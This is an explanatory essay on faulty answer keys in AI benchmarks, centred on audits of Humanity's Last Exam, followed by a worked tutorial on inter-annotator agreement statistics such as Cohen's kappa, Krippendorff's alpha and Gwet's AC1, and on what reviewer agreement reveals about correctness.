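Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows what can happen when a large, well-funded project leaves little time for review. Organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, it contains 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them researchers, professors or holders of graduate degrees. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a worked solution. A program first put the question to several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. About 13,000 questions passed this test, from more than 70,000 attempts. The organisers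 paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and every contributor with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper.

The prize went to questions that models got wrong, and a wrong answer key is an easy way to produce one. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key that no model matched. All 2,100 would have passed, making up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers.

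Some evidence suggests that faults are more common among the hardest questions. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, gave 17 groups of experts a shuffled list of the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. The experts wanted changes to 16 of the 20 hardest and 5 of the 20 easiest. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sensibly required question authors to review their questions again if no model could solve them. Writing out the solutions also led several authors to find their own mistakes, although HLE required worked solutions too.

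HLE's human review had two rounds. In the first, one to three people with graduate degrees in the field scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and some of the better reviewers picked the questions to include. The scores mostly measured difficulty and polish. According to the instructions, a review would take an estimated three to five minutes. Reviewers were asked whether the answer made sense, but they didn't have to check it if they lacked the knowledge or would have needed more than five minutes to solve the question. They could mark a question "unsure" if they had doubts. A reviewer who had no doubts after four minutes had mostly established that the answer looked plausible, as wrong answers written by experts usually do.

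The organisers hired students to solve a sample of the questions in full, offered rewards for errors reported after the release, and ran two audits of 200 questions each. After the first audit, they removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble. In the second, experts still disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of the questions, even after the question writers had a chance to defend them.

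In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI for science, published its own audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the lab combined human reviewers with AI-based analysis and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with published research. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

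Apparently in reply, Phan and colleagues estimated expert disagreement at about 18% in a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They say the figure would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. They give three reasons for not relying on a single reviewer. The reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that settles the question. Some answers come from the question author's own experiments and aren't in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, which a reviewer looking for a perfect answer may reject.

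The first reason is a good one, and it probably explains part of the gap between 18% and 29%. The second also counts against the questions, because nobody can review an answer that only the author can know. The third is a matter for the task description, and a question that requires the most plausible option should include that instruction. The question authors also took part in settling the disputes. They know their questions best, but they have a prize and a co-authorship to defend, so 18% could be too low just as 29% could be too high. Phan and colleagues promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to incorporate corrections.

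The problem affects physics as well as biology and chemistry. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 HLE physics questions that required multi-step reasoning and found 16 whose recorded answer was wrong or physically impossible.

*HLE-Verified*, from Alibaba, is the most thorough re-examination so far and covers all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts checked each question, and several leading models tried it eight times. A question could go back to the experts if strong models all failed it, but agreement among models didn't count as proof that the answer key was right. Alibaba's own reviewers then made the decision. In the second stage, two teams of experts separately repaired the questions that seemed fixable, and Alibaba's reviewers chose between the repairs or combined them. The result was 668 verified questions, 1,143 revised ones and 689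 uncertain ones.

The exam has more than 668 good questions. The reviewers wanted positive evidence that a question was sound, because leaving out a good question does little harm, while keeping a bad one distorts scores. The 1,143 revised questions include some where only the worked solution changed, which doesn't affect scores. Many other repairs were to notation, which accounted for 94.6% of the faults in the wording of computer science questions. The uncertain group partly reflects who was on the team. The team's repairs covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and most of the unverified engineering and humanities questions ended up as uncertain. Each uncertain question has a note on why it is in doubt and what kind of expert could settle it.

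Some of the revisions are debatable as well. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next words and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. It asks what acceptance rate to expect in a test where the same model plays both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because the two roles run slightly different calculations on the chip and the rounding differs. HLE-Verified changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical rate. An engineer who has run this test could defend the original answer, which seems to be the sort of hands-on knowledge that Phan and colleagues wanted HLE to include. Unless the question specifies the theoretical or the measured rate, "ambiguous" would have been a safer verdict than "wrong".

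## How agreement between annotators is measured

Many of the dataset papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed report agreement without interpreting it. Agreement is hard to interpret because the same 200 pairs of verdicts can give a value of 0.92, 0.29, 0.33 or 0.91, depending on the statistic.

Agreement can be measured between annotators' labels or between reviewers' verdicts on items that already have keys. In the first case, two people read the shop's customer messages and each answers "yes" or "no". In the second, each reviewer judges an existing item "correct" or "incorrect". People who build a dataset usually label the inputs afresh, while people who check a released benchmark usually review the existing items. The formulas are the same for both.

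### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers check the same 200 refund items.

| | Second says correct | Second says incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says correct | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| First says incorrect | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the two give the same verdict, here (180 + 4) / 200 = 0.92.

Some of that agreement would happen even if the verdicts were unrelated. If each reviewer still said "incorrect" on 6% of the items but picked them at random, both would say "correct" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the items and "incorrect" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.887.

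In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that subtracts this part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the amount by which the reviewers' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. For the refund items, kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than chance predicts.

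### Why rare faults lower kappa

Now suppose the two reviewers check a much worse set of 200 items. They disagree on 16 again, 8 in each direction, but they both say "correct" on 100 and both say "incorrect" on 84. Observed agreement is still 0.92. Each reviewer says "correct" on 54% of the items, so chance agreement is 0.54² + 0.46² = 0.503, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.84.

In the first set, both annotators nearly always say "correct", so they would often agree by chance, and their agreement can exceed the chance level by at most 0.113. Their 16 disagreements lower agreement by 0.08, which is 71% of that margin. In the second set the margin is 0.497, so the same 0.08 is only 16% of it.

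Benchmark checks usually resemble the first set, where each reviewer flags 6% of the items. Gema and colleagues estimate that a similar share of MMLU questions, 6.49%, are faulty. Their annotators' kappas ranged from 0.64 to 1.0, but they come from five subjects in which 13 to 57% of the questions were faulty. The same annotators would probably have had lower kappas in a typical subject.

Kappa can be low even when observed agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example. It pairs medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted online with answers written by doctors. Two other doctors judged each of 2,000 answers. Both accepted 1,804 and both rejected 4. They disagreed on the other 192, with each doctor accepting 96 that the other rejected. Observed agreement was 0.904, chance agreement 0.905, and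 kappa −0.011.

The paper calls kappa "uninformative" here, but it seems quite informative. Each column of verdicts contains 5% rejections. If the doctors had rejected answers at random at that rate, both would have rejected about 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 5 of the same answers, and they managed 4. The benchmark kept only answers that both doctors accepted, which is a cautious rule. But another pair of doctors would probably have thrown out a largely different 10%. (To its credit, the paper's appendix says that the doctors' agreement can't be distinguished from chance.)

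Kappa is zero whenever one reviewer gives every item the same verdict and the other does not. The first reviewer passed 94% of the 200 refund items, so if the second had passed all of them, observed agreement and chance agreement would both be 0.94. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used two annotators to check each stage of an automatic pipeline, reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason. If both reviewers pass every item, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

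Kappa can differ just as much depending on whether reviewers label the items or look for faults in the key. Suppose the reviewers of the first 200 items write down their own "yes" or "no" before seeing the key, and call the key incorrect if it differs from their answer. With only two possible answers, they give the same answer exactly when they give the same verdict on the key, so observed agreement is 0.92 either way. If half the keys are "yes" and each reviewer's 12 flagged items divide evenly between "yes" and "no" keys, each reviewer answers "yes" 100 times. Chance agreement on the answers is then 0.5, and kappa is 0.84, compared with 0.29 for the verdicts. The 0.29 is the relevant figure for checking a benchmark because it measures whether the reviewers find the same faults, while the 0.84 means that they can tell a refund request from other messages.

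### Agreement on "incorrect" alone

The simplest remedy is to compute agreement for each verdict separately. Agreement on "incorrect" is twice the number of items that both reviewers marked "incorrect", divided by the total number of "incorrect" verdicts. In the first set that is 2 × 4 / (12 + 12) = 0.33, and in the second it is 2 × 84 / (92 + 92) = 0.91. Agreement on "correct" is 0.96 in the first set and 0.93 in the second.

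These numbers are easy to interpret. If someone picks one of the 24 "incorrect" verdicts in the first set at random, there is a one in three chance that the other reviewer also marked that item incorrect. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) recommends reporting agreement this way because doctors similarly want to know how likely a colleague is to make the same diagnosis.

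Agreement on "incorrect" is not corrected for chance, so it helps to compare it with the score reviewers would get by flagging items at random. That score equals the share of items they flag, which is 0.06 in the first set and 0.46 in the second. The 0.33 is therefore well above the chance level of 0.06. For the Bangladeshi doctors, agreement is 0.04, against 0.05 for random flagging.

When faults are rare, kappa is roughly equal to this measure, the agreement on faults. Suppose the shop adds thousands of sound items to the first set and both reviewers pass all of them. The 4 shared flags and the 16 disagreements don't change, and kappa rises from 0.29 towards a limit of 0.33. A low kappa then means that the reviewers flag different items. Observed agreement can still be high because it mostly counts items that both reviewers passed, so the low kappa isn't much of a paradox.

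Percent agreement has the same problem. McHugh's 2012 guide for medical researchers sensibly advises reporting it alongside kappa, but adds that well-trained raters who do little guessing can safely rely on percent agreement. Her concern about kappa is fair, because it computes chance agreement as if the raters had guessed on every item, and trained reviewers don't. But percent agreement isn't safe either when faults are rare. A reviewer who passes all 200 refund items without reading them will agree with the first reviewer on 94% of them, more than the two real reviewers did.

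### Gwet's AC1

Another remedy changes the definition of chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 in 2001. He assumes that reviewers are certain about most items and toss a coin for the rest. On any item where at least one of them is tossing a coin, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of such items. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet approximates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "incorrect" verdicts. This is 1 when the verdicts are half and half and falls towards 0 as one verdict takes over. The result is

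chance agreement for AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

and the rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. For the first set, 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. For the second set it is 0.84.

AC1 appeals to people who feel that reviewers with 92% agreement must be at least somewhat reliable. In simulations cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did.

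The main objection to AC1 comes from Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If two reviewers who flag items at the same rate p judge independently, 2p(1 − p) is the probability that they disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which seems odd, and for a given observed agreement it rises as faults get rarer. In their example, two raters each say "positive" 90% of the time and never say "negative" about the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet their AC1 is 0.76, while their kappa is −0.11.

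Two reviewers who each flag 12 of the 200 refund items at random can also expect a high AC1, about 0.87, and the real reviewers scored 0.91. Ahmed and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.894 for their doctors, alongside the kappa of −0.011. In a second check, two annotators judged whether 500 questions had kept their meaning after a language model rewrote them in another language or script. Each annotator flagged five questions, with none in common, yet AC1 was 0.98.

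AC1 also depends on how many categories the review form offers. Menzner and Leidner show this with three annotators who marked kinds of bias in four news sentences, from a list of 31 kinds. The annotators never used 20 of them. When each kind is treated as a separate yes/no decision, AC1 is 0.90 with all 31 kinds and 0.65 with only the 11 that were used. A version of kappa is 0.23 in both cases. The same applies to a benchmark review that asks for the type of fault, so a long list of rare faults will raise its AC1. Calculating AC1 over the full list is appropriate only if every reviewer considered every fault on it.

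A third coefficient, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa), sets chance agreement at 0.5. PABAK is 0.84 for both sets of refund items, so it does not distinguish between them.

Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, because otherwise it is tempting to report the highest one. They use the others to check how much the choice matters. With two reviewers, it is probably best to report the four counts, as Ahmed and colleagues do, so that readers can compute whichever coefficient they prefer.

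### How uncertain a kappa is

A kappa from a sample of items is an estimate, and with rare faults it is a poor one. A common approximation for its standard error is

standard error = √(observed × (1 − observed) / number of items) / (1 − chance)

For the first set, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) / 0.113 = 0.17. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.04 to 0.62. The shop therefore can't tell from 200 items whether its reviewers agree on faults fairly well or no better than chance.

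The interval is wide because the formula divides by one minus the chance agreement, which is small here. McHugh gives an example similar to the refund items, with 222 observations and an observed agreement of 0.94, but with a lower chance agreement of 0.57. Its standard error is 0.037, and the interval around a kappa of 0.85 runs from 0.78 to 0.92.

A longer formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969, reproduced in the lecture notes *Wonders of Biostatistics* (2012), gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.54 for the refund items. This interval excludes zero, while the other includes it. The difference deserves little weight, because both formulas are approximations for large samples and the result here depends on only 4 shared flags.

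Resampling the data, a method called the bootstrap, avoids these formulas:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200, putting each back before the next draw, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute kappa on the drawn items.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap is especially useful with three or more reviewers. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the usual variance formula for the multi-reviewer kappa is invalid for confidence intervals, although SPSS and other statistics packages include it. But the bootstrap can't add faults that are missing from the sample, so with 4 shared flags it will also give a wide range.

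If the 200 items the reviewers judged are a sample from the benchmark, the observed agreement of 0.92 has a confidence interval of about 0.88 to 0.96. McHugh thinks percent agreement hardly needs an interval because it is a direct measure, but that is true only if the reviewers judged every item in the benchmark.

The interval around 0.29 narrows slowly as items are added, and the shop would need about 2,200 items to bring it down to 0.1 either way. It could instead give the reviewers a sample with many suspect items, so that they find more faults per hour. But that also changes chance agreement, so the kappa would be a poor estimate of the kappa on a random sample from the same benchmark.

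### Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa

Cohen's kappa calculates expected chance agreement from each reviewer's own rate of flagging items. Scott's pi pools both reviewers' verdicts and assumes they flag items at the same rate. In the first set, each reviewer flagged 12 items, so the two coefficients are equal. They differ when one reviewer flags more items than the other.

Suppose one reviewer flags 10 of 200 items as incorrect and the other flags 40, with 8 in common. They disagree on 34 items, so observed agreement is 0.83. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, so kappa is 0.26. For Scott's pi, the pooled share of "incorrect" verdicts is 50 out of 400, or 0.125. Chance agreement is then 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.781, so pi is 0.22.

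Cohen's kappa is higher than Scott's pi when two reviewers are unequally strict, because kappa assumes they would agree less often by chance. It is strange for reviewers to get a higher score because of this difference, and pi is the better choice if the project treats its reviewers as interchangeable. Kappa fits a comparison of two particular judges, for example a senior expert and one language model.

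Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to three or more reviewers. Despite its name it generalises Scott's pi. For one item with n verdicts, of which c are "correct" and d are "incorrect", the agreement is the share of pairs of reviewers who agree:

agreement on the item = (c(c − 1) + d(d − 1)) / (n(n − 1))

Observed agreement is the average of this over all items. Chance agreement is the squared share of "correct" among all verdicts plus the squared share of "incorrect". (Anyone who copies the formula from James should watch out, because it uses the letter N for both the number of annotators and the number of items.)

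Here is a small example with three reviewers and ten items.

| Items | Say correct | Say incorrect | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

All annotators agree on seven items, and one third of annotator pairs agree on each of the other three, so observed agreement is (7 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. Of the 30 verdicts, 23 are "correct" and 7 are "incorrect", so chance agreement is 0.767² + 0.233² = 0.642. Fleiss' kappa is (0.8 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) = 0.44.

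The three reviewers can differ from item to item, which suits large projects, but each item must have the same number of verdicts.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Real projects have gaps. Someone falls ill, or skips the items outside their field. Krippendorff's alpha copes with this by counting disagreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

If the third reviewer in the small example had not reviewed two of the six items that everyone marked correct, there would be 28 verdicts, 21 "correct" and 7 "incorrect".

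1. For each item, find the share of reviewer pairs that disagree. It is 2/3 for each of the three disputed items and 0 for the rest.
2. Average these shares, weighting each item by its number of verdicts. Observed disagreement is 3 × 3 × 2/3 / 28 = 0.214.
3. Work out how often two verdicts drawn at random from all 28 would differ, without putting the first one back. Expected disagreement is 2 × 21 × 7 / (28 × 27) = 0.389.
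4. Alpha is 1 − 0.214 / 0.389 = 0.45.

Alpha would have been 0.46 with no verdicts missing. Fleiss' kappa would have to leave out the two incomplete items, which would lower it from 0.44 to 0.39. Alpha leaves out an item only if it has a single verdict, because there is no second verdict to compare it with.

Alpha pools all the verdicts, as Scott's pi does, so James is mistaken in stating that it is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators, unordered labels and no missing values. Alpha differs from pi only in that it calculates expected disagreement by drawing two verdicts from the pool without putting the first back. Menzner and Leidner show the same for their multi-label version of the coefficient. With M verdicts in total, this makes expected disagreement larger than in pi by a factor of M / (M − 1). In the example with the strict and the lenient reviewer, kappa is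 0.26, pi is 0.223 and alpha is 0.225. The correction hardly matters there because there are 400 verdicts, but with 20 it would have added about 0.04.

Alpha also tends to be low when one verdict dominates. *RedactionBench* (2026) computed it separately for passages that must be blacked out and for harmless ones. Within each kind, the annotators nearly all gave the same verdict, so expected disagreement was close to zero and alpha was low even where raw agreement was high.

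### Weighted kappa

Verdicts sometimes have an order, such as "sound", "minor fault" and "serious fault". Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, but weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives more weight to a two-step disagreement than to a one-step disagreement. The two-step disagreement counts twice as much with linear weights and four times as much with quadratic weights. Like alpha, weighted kappa is 1 minus observed over expected disagreement, but both are weighted sums, and expected disagreement is calculated from each reviewer's own verdict frequencies.

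Suppose two reviewers grade 100 items. They agree on 72, grading 60 "sound", 6 "minor fault" and 6 "serious fault". They are one step apart on the other 28, with 20 split between "sound" and "minor fault" and 8 between "minor fault" and "serious fault". Each reviewer gives the harsher grade in half of each group. Plain kappa is 0.39, but kappa is 0.53 with linear weights and 0.68 with quadratic weights. A paper that reports a weighted kappa therefore has to specify the weights, and the result should not be compared with a plain kappa from another paper.

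When Ahmed and colleagues had two doctors grade models' answers on a five-point scale, the doctors gave the same grade 62.5% of the time and were within one step 93.8% of the time. The grades were well spread out, and the quadratic kappa was 0.76. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tested a system for extracting the reasoning from court judgments. On one of its rating scales, the raters gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, but nearly all the ratings fell in one category, and kappa was −0.11 with either kind of weights.

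### Answers that aren't simple verdicts

Annotators checking a benchmark can often choose several labels for an item, such as every fault it has. If one reviewer records "wrong key" and another records "wrong key" and "unclear question", exact matching is too strict because it counts this as complete disagreement. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of labels they share by the number of distinct labels that either used, which gives 1/2 here. A variant called MASI gives partly overlapping sets a lower score than Jaccard does, and reduces it more when each set contains a label that the other lacks. One minus either score can serve as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha.

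When annotators mark passages of text, there is no list of the passages they didn't mark, so nobody can count the ones both left unmarked. James describes the usual solution, which is to treat one annotator's marks as the correct answer and score the other's against them with F1. If one marks 10 passages, the other marks 14, and 9 are identical, F1 is 2 × 9 / (10 + 14) = 0.75. This is the same calculation as agreement on "incorrect". Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, instead use a kappa that assumes a very large number of possible findings. As with the shop's thousands of extra sound items, kappa then becomes the agreement on what the annotators did mark.

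For free-text answers, someone first has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and that judgment needs checking too. For numeric answers, the project first has to decide how much rounding to allow. Observed agreement is then often enough for both types, because chance agreement is close to zero. For example, two people guessing the length of the path taken by a hawk's prey will almost never write the same number.

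Ratings on a continuous scale need a different measure, usually the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters and noise. Ordinary correlation doesn't measure agreement. If one grader always gives exactly two points less than the other, their scores are perfectly correlated even though they never match.

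| Situation | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two particular judges, unordered verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
| Two interchangeable reviewers | Scott's pi |
| Three or more reviewers, equal number of verdicts per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing verdicts, or unequal numbers | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two reviewers, ordered verdicts | weighted kappa |
| Several labels per item | alpha with Jaccard or MASI |
| Marked passages | F1 |
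| Continuous ratings | intraclass correlation |
| Rare faults | the usual coefficient, agreement on "incorrect", and the raw counts |

### What counts as high agreement

Papers often describe their kappa with a word, usually one from Landis and Koch (1977). They called a kappa of 0 or below "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary and gave no evidence for them. Krippendorff's stricter convention for alpha is to rely on data that reach at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard the rest. McHugh, with clinical laboratories in mind, calls a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "weak" and 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate", and considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate.

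Depending on the scale, a value of 0.65 is substantial, moderate or too low to use. None of these scales accounts for how common faults are, although the same 16 disagreements gave a kappa of 0.29 in one set of refund items and 0.84 in the other. The scales also don't account for the width of the interval, which for the kappa of 0.29 runs from "poor" to "substantial".

Vach and Gerke object most strongly to using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, as many papers now do. The labels were meant for kappa, and AC1 is nearly always higher, often much higher. The two reviewers of the first 200 refund items have "fair" agreement by kappa but "almost perfect" agreement by AC1, even though they flagged only four items in common.

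## What agreement does and does not show about correctness

Suppose two reviewers give the same verdict on 92% of a benchmark's items, as the shop's reviewers did. On the other 8%, one says "correct" and the other says "incorrect", so exactly one is right. On each item in the 92%, both are right or both are wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 96%.

Estimating reviewers' accuracy from how often they agree requires an assumption about their errors. The usual assumption is that every reviewer is right with the same probability r and that reviewers err independently. With two possible verdicts, two reviewers then agree on r² + (1 − r)² of the items, so an agreement of 0.92 gives r = 0.958. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, uses the version of this formula for three possible answers and converts a pairwise agreement of 0.717 into an accuracy of 0.839.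 Its formula also predicts that all three annotators will agree 59% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

With two possible verdicts, the equation has a second solution, r = 0.042, because reviewers who are nearly always wrong agree exactly as often as reviewers who are nearly always right. It is implausible that reviewers are nearly always wrong across a whole dataset, but they can easily be nearly always wrong on one kind of item. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers can observe how often annotators agree, but not how often they are right.

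### High agreement on a wrong key

Annotators can agree because a rule dictates their answer. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) gives an example from ACE, an annotation project whose 2002 guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counts as stating that she is located there. Annotators who follow the rule will agree, although on one clear reading she has left. Aroyo and Welty call this "perfuming" the agreement scores.

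Shared knowledge can mislead people too. One sentence in their medical data mentions the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts knew that haemophilia causes the disease, so they marked the sentence as saying so. Crowd workers, who read more literally, did not mark it that way.

Reviewers can also agree because they can all see the answer key. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), native speakers of eleven languages and Claude Sonnet 5 each checked models' answers to translated maths problems, with the question and the key in front of them. Claude and the human reviewers agreed on whether the answer was right in 97.8% of cases, a kappa of 0.93. But the Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems had lost the words "with spots" from a clause about one character's puppies. The key, 89%, counts those puppies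 as spotted, while the translated text gives 11%. The models mostly answered 11%, and all twelve scored zero on those versions. The human reviewers checked 32 of these answers and marked them all wrong.

Beesetty had also asked whether the model noticed an important detail and then dropped it, and disagreement on this question exposed the fault. Claude said yes for 27 of the 32 answers, and the reviewers said yes for 4. Reading the items on which they disagreed revealed the missing words. A second set of reviewers, who did not know about this, later said yes for 8, and one of them explained the problem in an unprompted note.

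Working conditions can also produce agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found repeated reports of workers hiding their own view because a deviating answer can cost them their pay. James adds that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgments, which can raise agreement without making the answers more correct.

### Low agreement on a sound key

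If only one reviewer in ten knows the old paper that settles a question, the other nine may reject the item's answer even though it is correct. Humanity's Last Exam gives this as a reason not to trust a single dissenting reviewer. A majority of reviewers could be wrong for the same reason.

Low agreement can also come from one judge's instructions. On Beesetty's question about dropped details, Claude and the first reviewers had a kappa of 0.09 over 142 answers, which looks like evidence that nobody can apply the category consistently. But the two sets of reviewers had a kappa of 0.66 with each other on the answers where both gave a definite verdict. When Beesetty gave Claude the reviewers' instructions word for word, its kappa with the second set rose to 0.64. Most of the fault lay in the original prompt. (Both sets of reviewers had read the same example, so they may share a narrow reading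 of the category.)

Some items are harder to judge than others. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native speakers judged Persian idioms and proverbs that models had produced. They agreed most often, 94% of the time, on Qwen3's output, probably because a proverb that doesn't exist is easier to spot than one that is slightly off. The pattern is loose, since agreement was second highest for GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

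### Measuring the reviewers with known-good items

In a March 2026 study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how noisy expert verdicts can be. Its reviewers were four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. They reviewed 296 code changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that scores solutions by running tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They accepted 68% of the merged changes.

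So a change that had once been good enough had about a one in three chance of rejection. On average, the maintainers rated these changes 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they mostly objected to finishing touches. They also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its rescaled score is 50%. Before rescaling, the models' scores from the tests were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, and afterwards 24.2 points higher. METR concludes that roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests would not be merged, even allowing for the maintainers' noise. (The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback a human developer would get.)

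The correction is sensible but rough. With 47 changes, the 68% has a 95% interval of about 55 to 81%, which METR leaves out of its error bars. A raw score of 34% could therefore correspond to a corrected score between 42% and 62%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, the corrected score would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%. Measuring that rate would require having maintainers review changes known to be bad.

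The same method works for reviewing a benchmark. Each of the shop's reviewers flagged 12 of 200 items, or 6%. Suppose the shop had mixed in 50 items it knew to be correct, and a reviewer flagged 3 of those, which is also 6%. That reviewer's 12 flags would then be no evidence that the benchmark contains any faults.

The evidence that the known-good items are good has to come from something other than the reviewers' agreement, such as a worked-out answer. METR's standard is the project's own earlier decision to merge a change. If a maintainer later rejects one of those changes, either decision may be the mistake.

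### Error or variation

The discussion so far has assumed that every item has one right verdict, which reviewers can miss. Many researchers treat all disagreement as reviewer error because scoring needs a single answer key, so they settle it by adjudication or a vote, or drop the disputed items. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that this works for questions such as the capital of Italy, but argues that two different labels for the same item are often both plausible. She proposes calling such cases "human label variation" to distinguish them from errors such as slips of attention.

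One of Aroyo and Welty's example sentences says that DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while a quick reader will find no such claim. Aroyo and Welty take this disagreement as a useful sign that the sentence is vague, which seems right. They also hold that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". That is harder to accept, especially since the same article reports how accurate the crowd (0.81) and the experts (0.79) were, and measuring accuracy requires correct answers.

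Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether differences between annotators are only noise around one true value. They used natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a text makes a statement true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). About 50 people rated each of 500 text-statement pairs on a sliding scale. If their differences were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump. Most pairs did have a single hump, but 20% had a substantial second one, and the curves with extra humps also tended to fit ratings that the researchers had held back. In one of the pairs with a second hump, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful.

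Missing context may not explain why people disagree, because in a smaller experiment they disagreed more when given more of it. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

### A hundred opinions per item

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each item in a dataset they called ChaosNLI. It includes 3,113 items on which the five original annotators had split three to two, drawn from SNLI and MNLI, two standard inference benchmarks. The new majority label differed from the benchmark's original label on 25% of these SNLI items and 32% of these MNLI items.

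In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. In another, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The answer key is entailment, but the new labels split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

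Known-good items help to interpret these splits. Nie and colleagues mixed in examples on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right. The remaining annotators' accuracy levelled off at around 92%. Carelessness could therefore account for a 93 to 7 split on an item with one right answer, but not for a 50 to 50 split.

The majorities were also fairly stable. A second group of 100 people labelled a sample of 200 items from each benchmark, and their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), which reuses the data, the sample leans towards items with high disagreement, so these figures describe contested items rather than the benchmarks as a whole.

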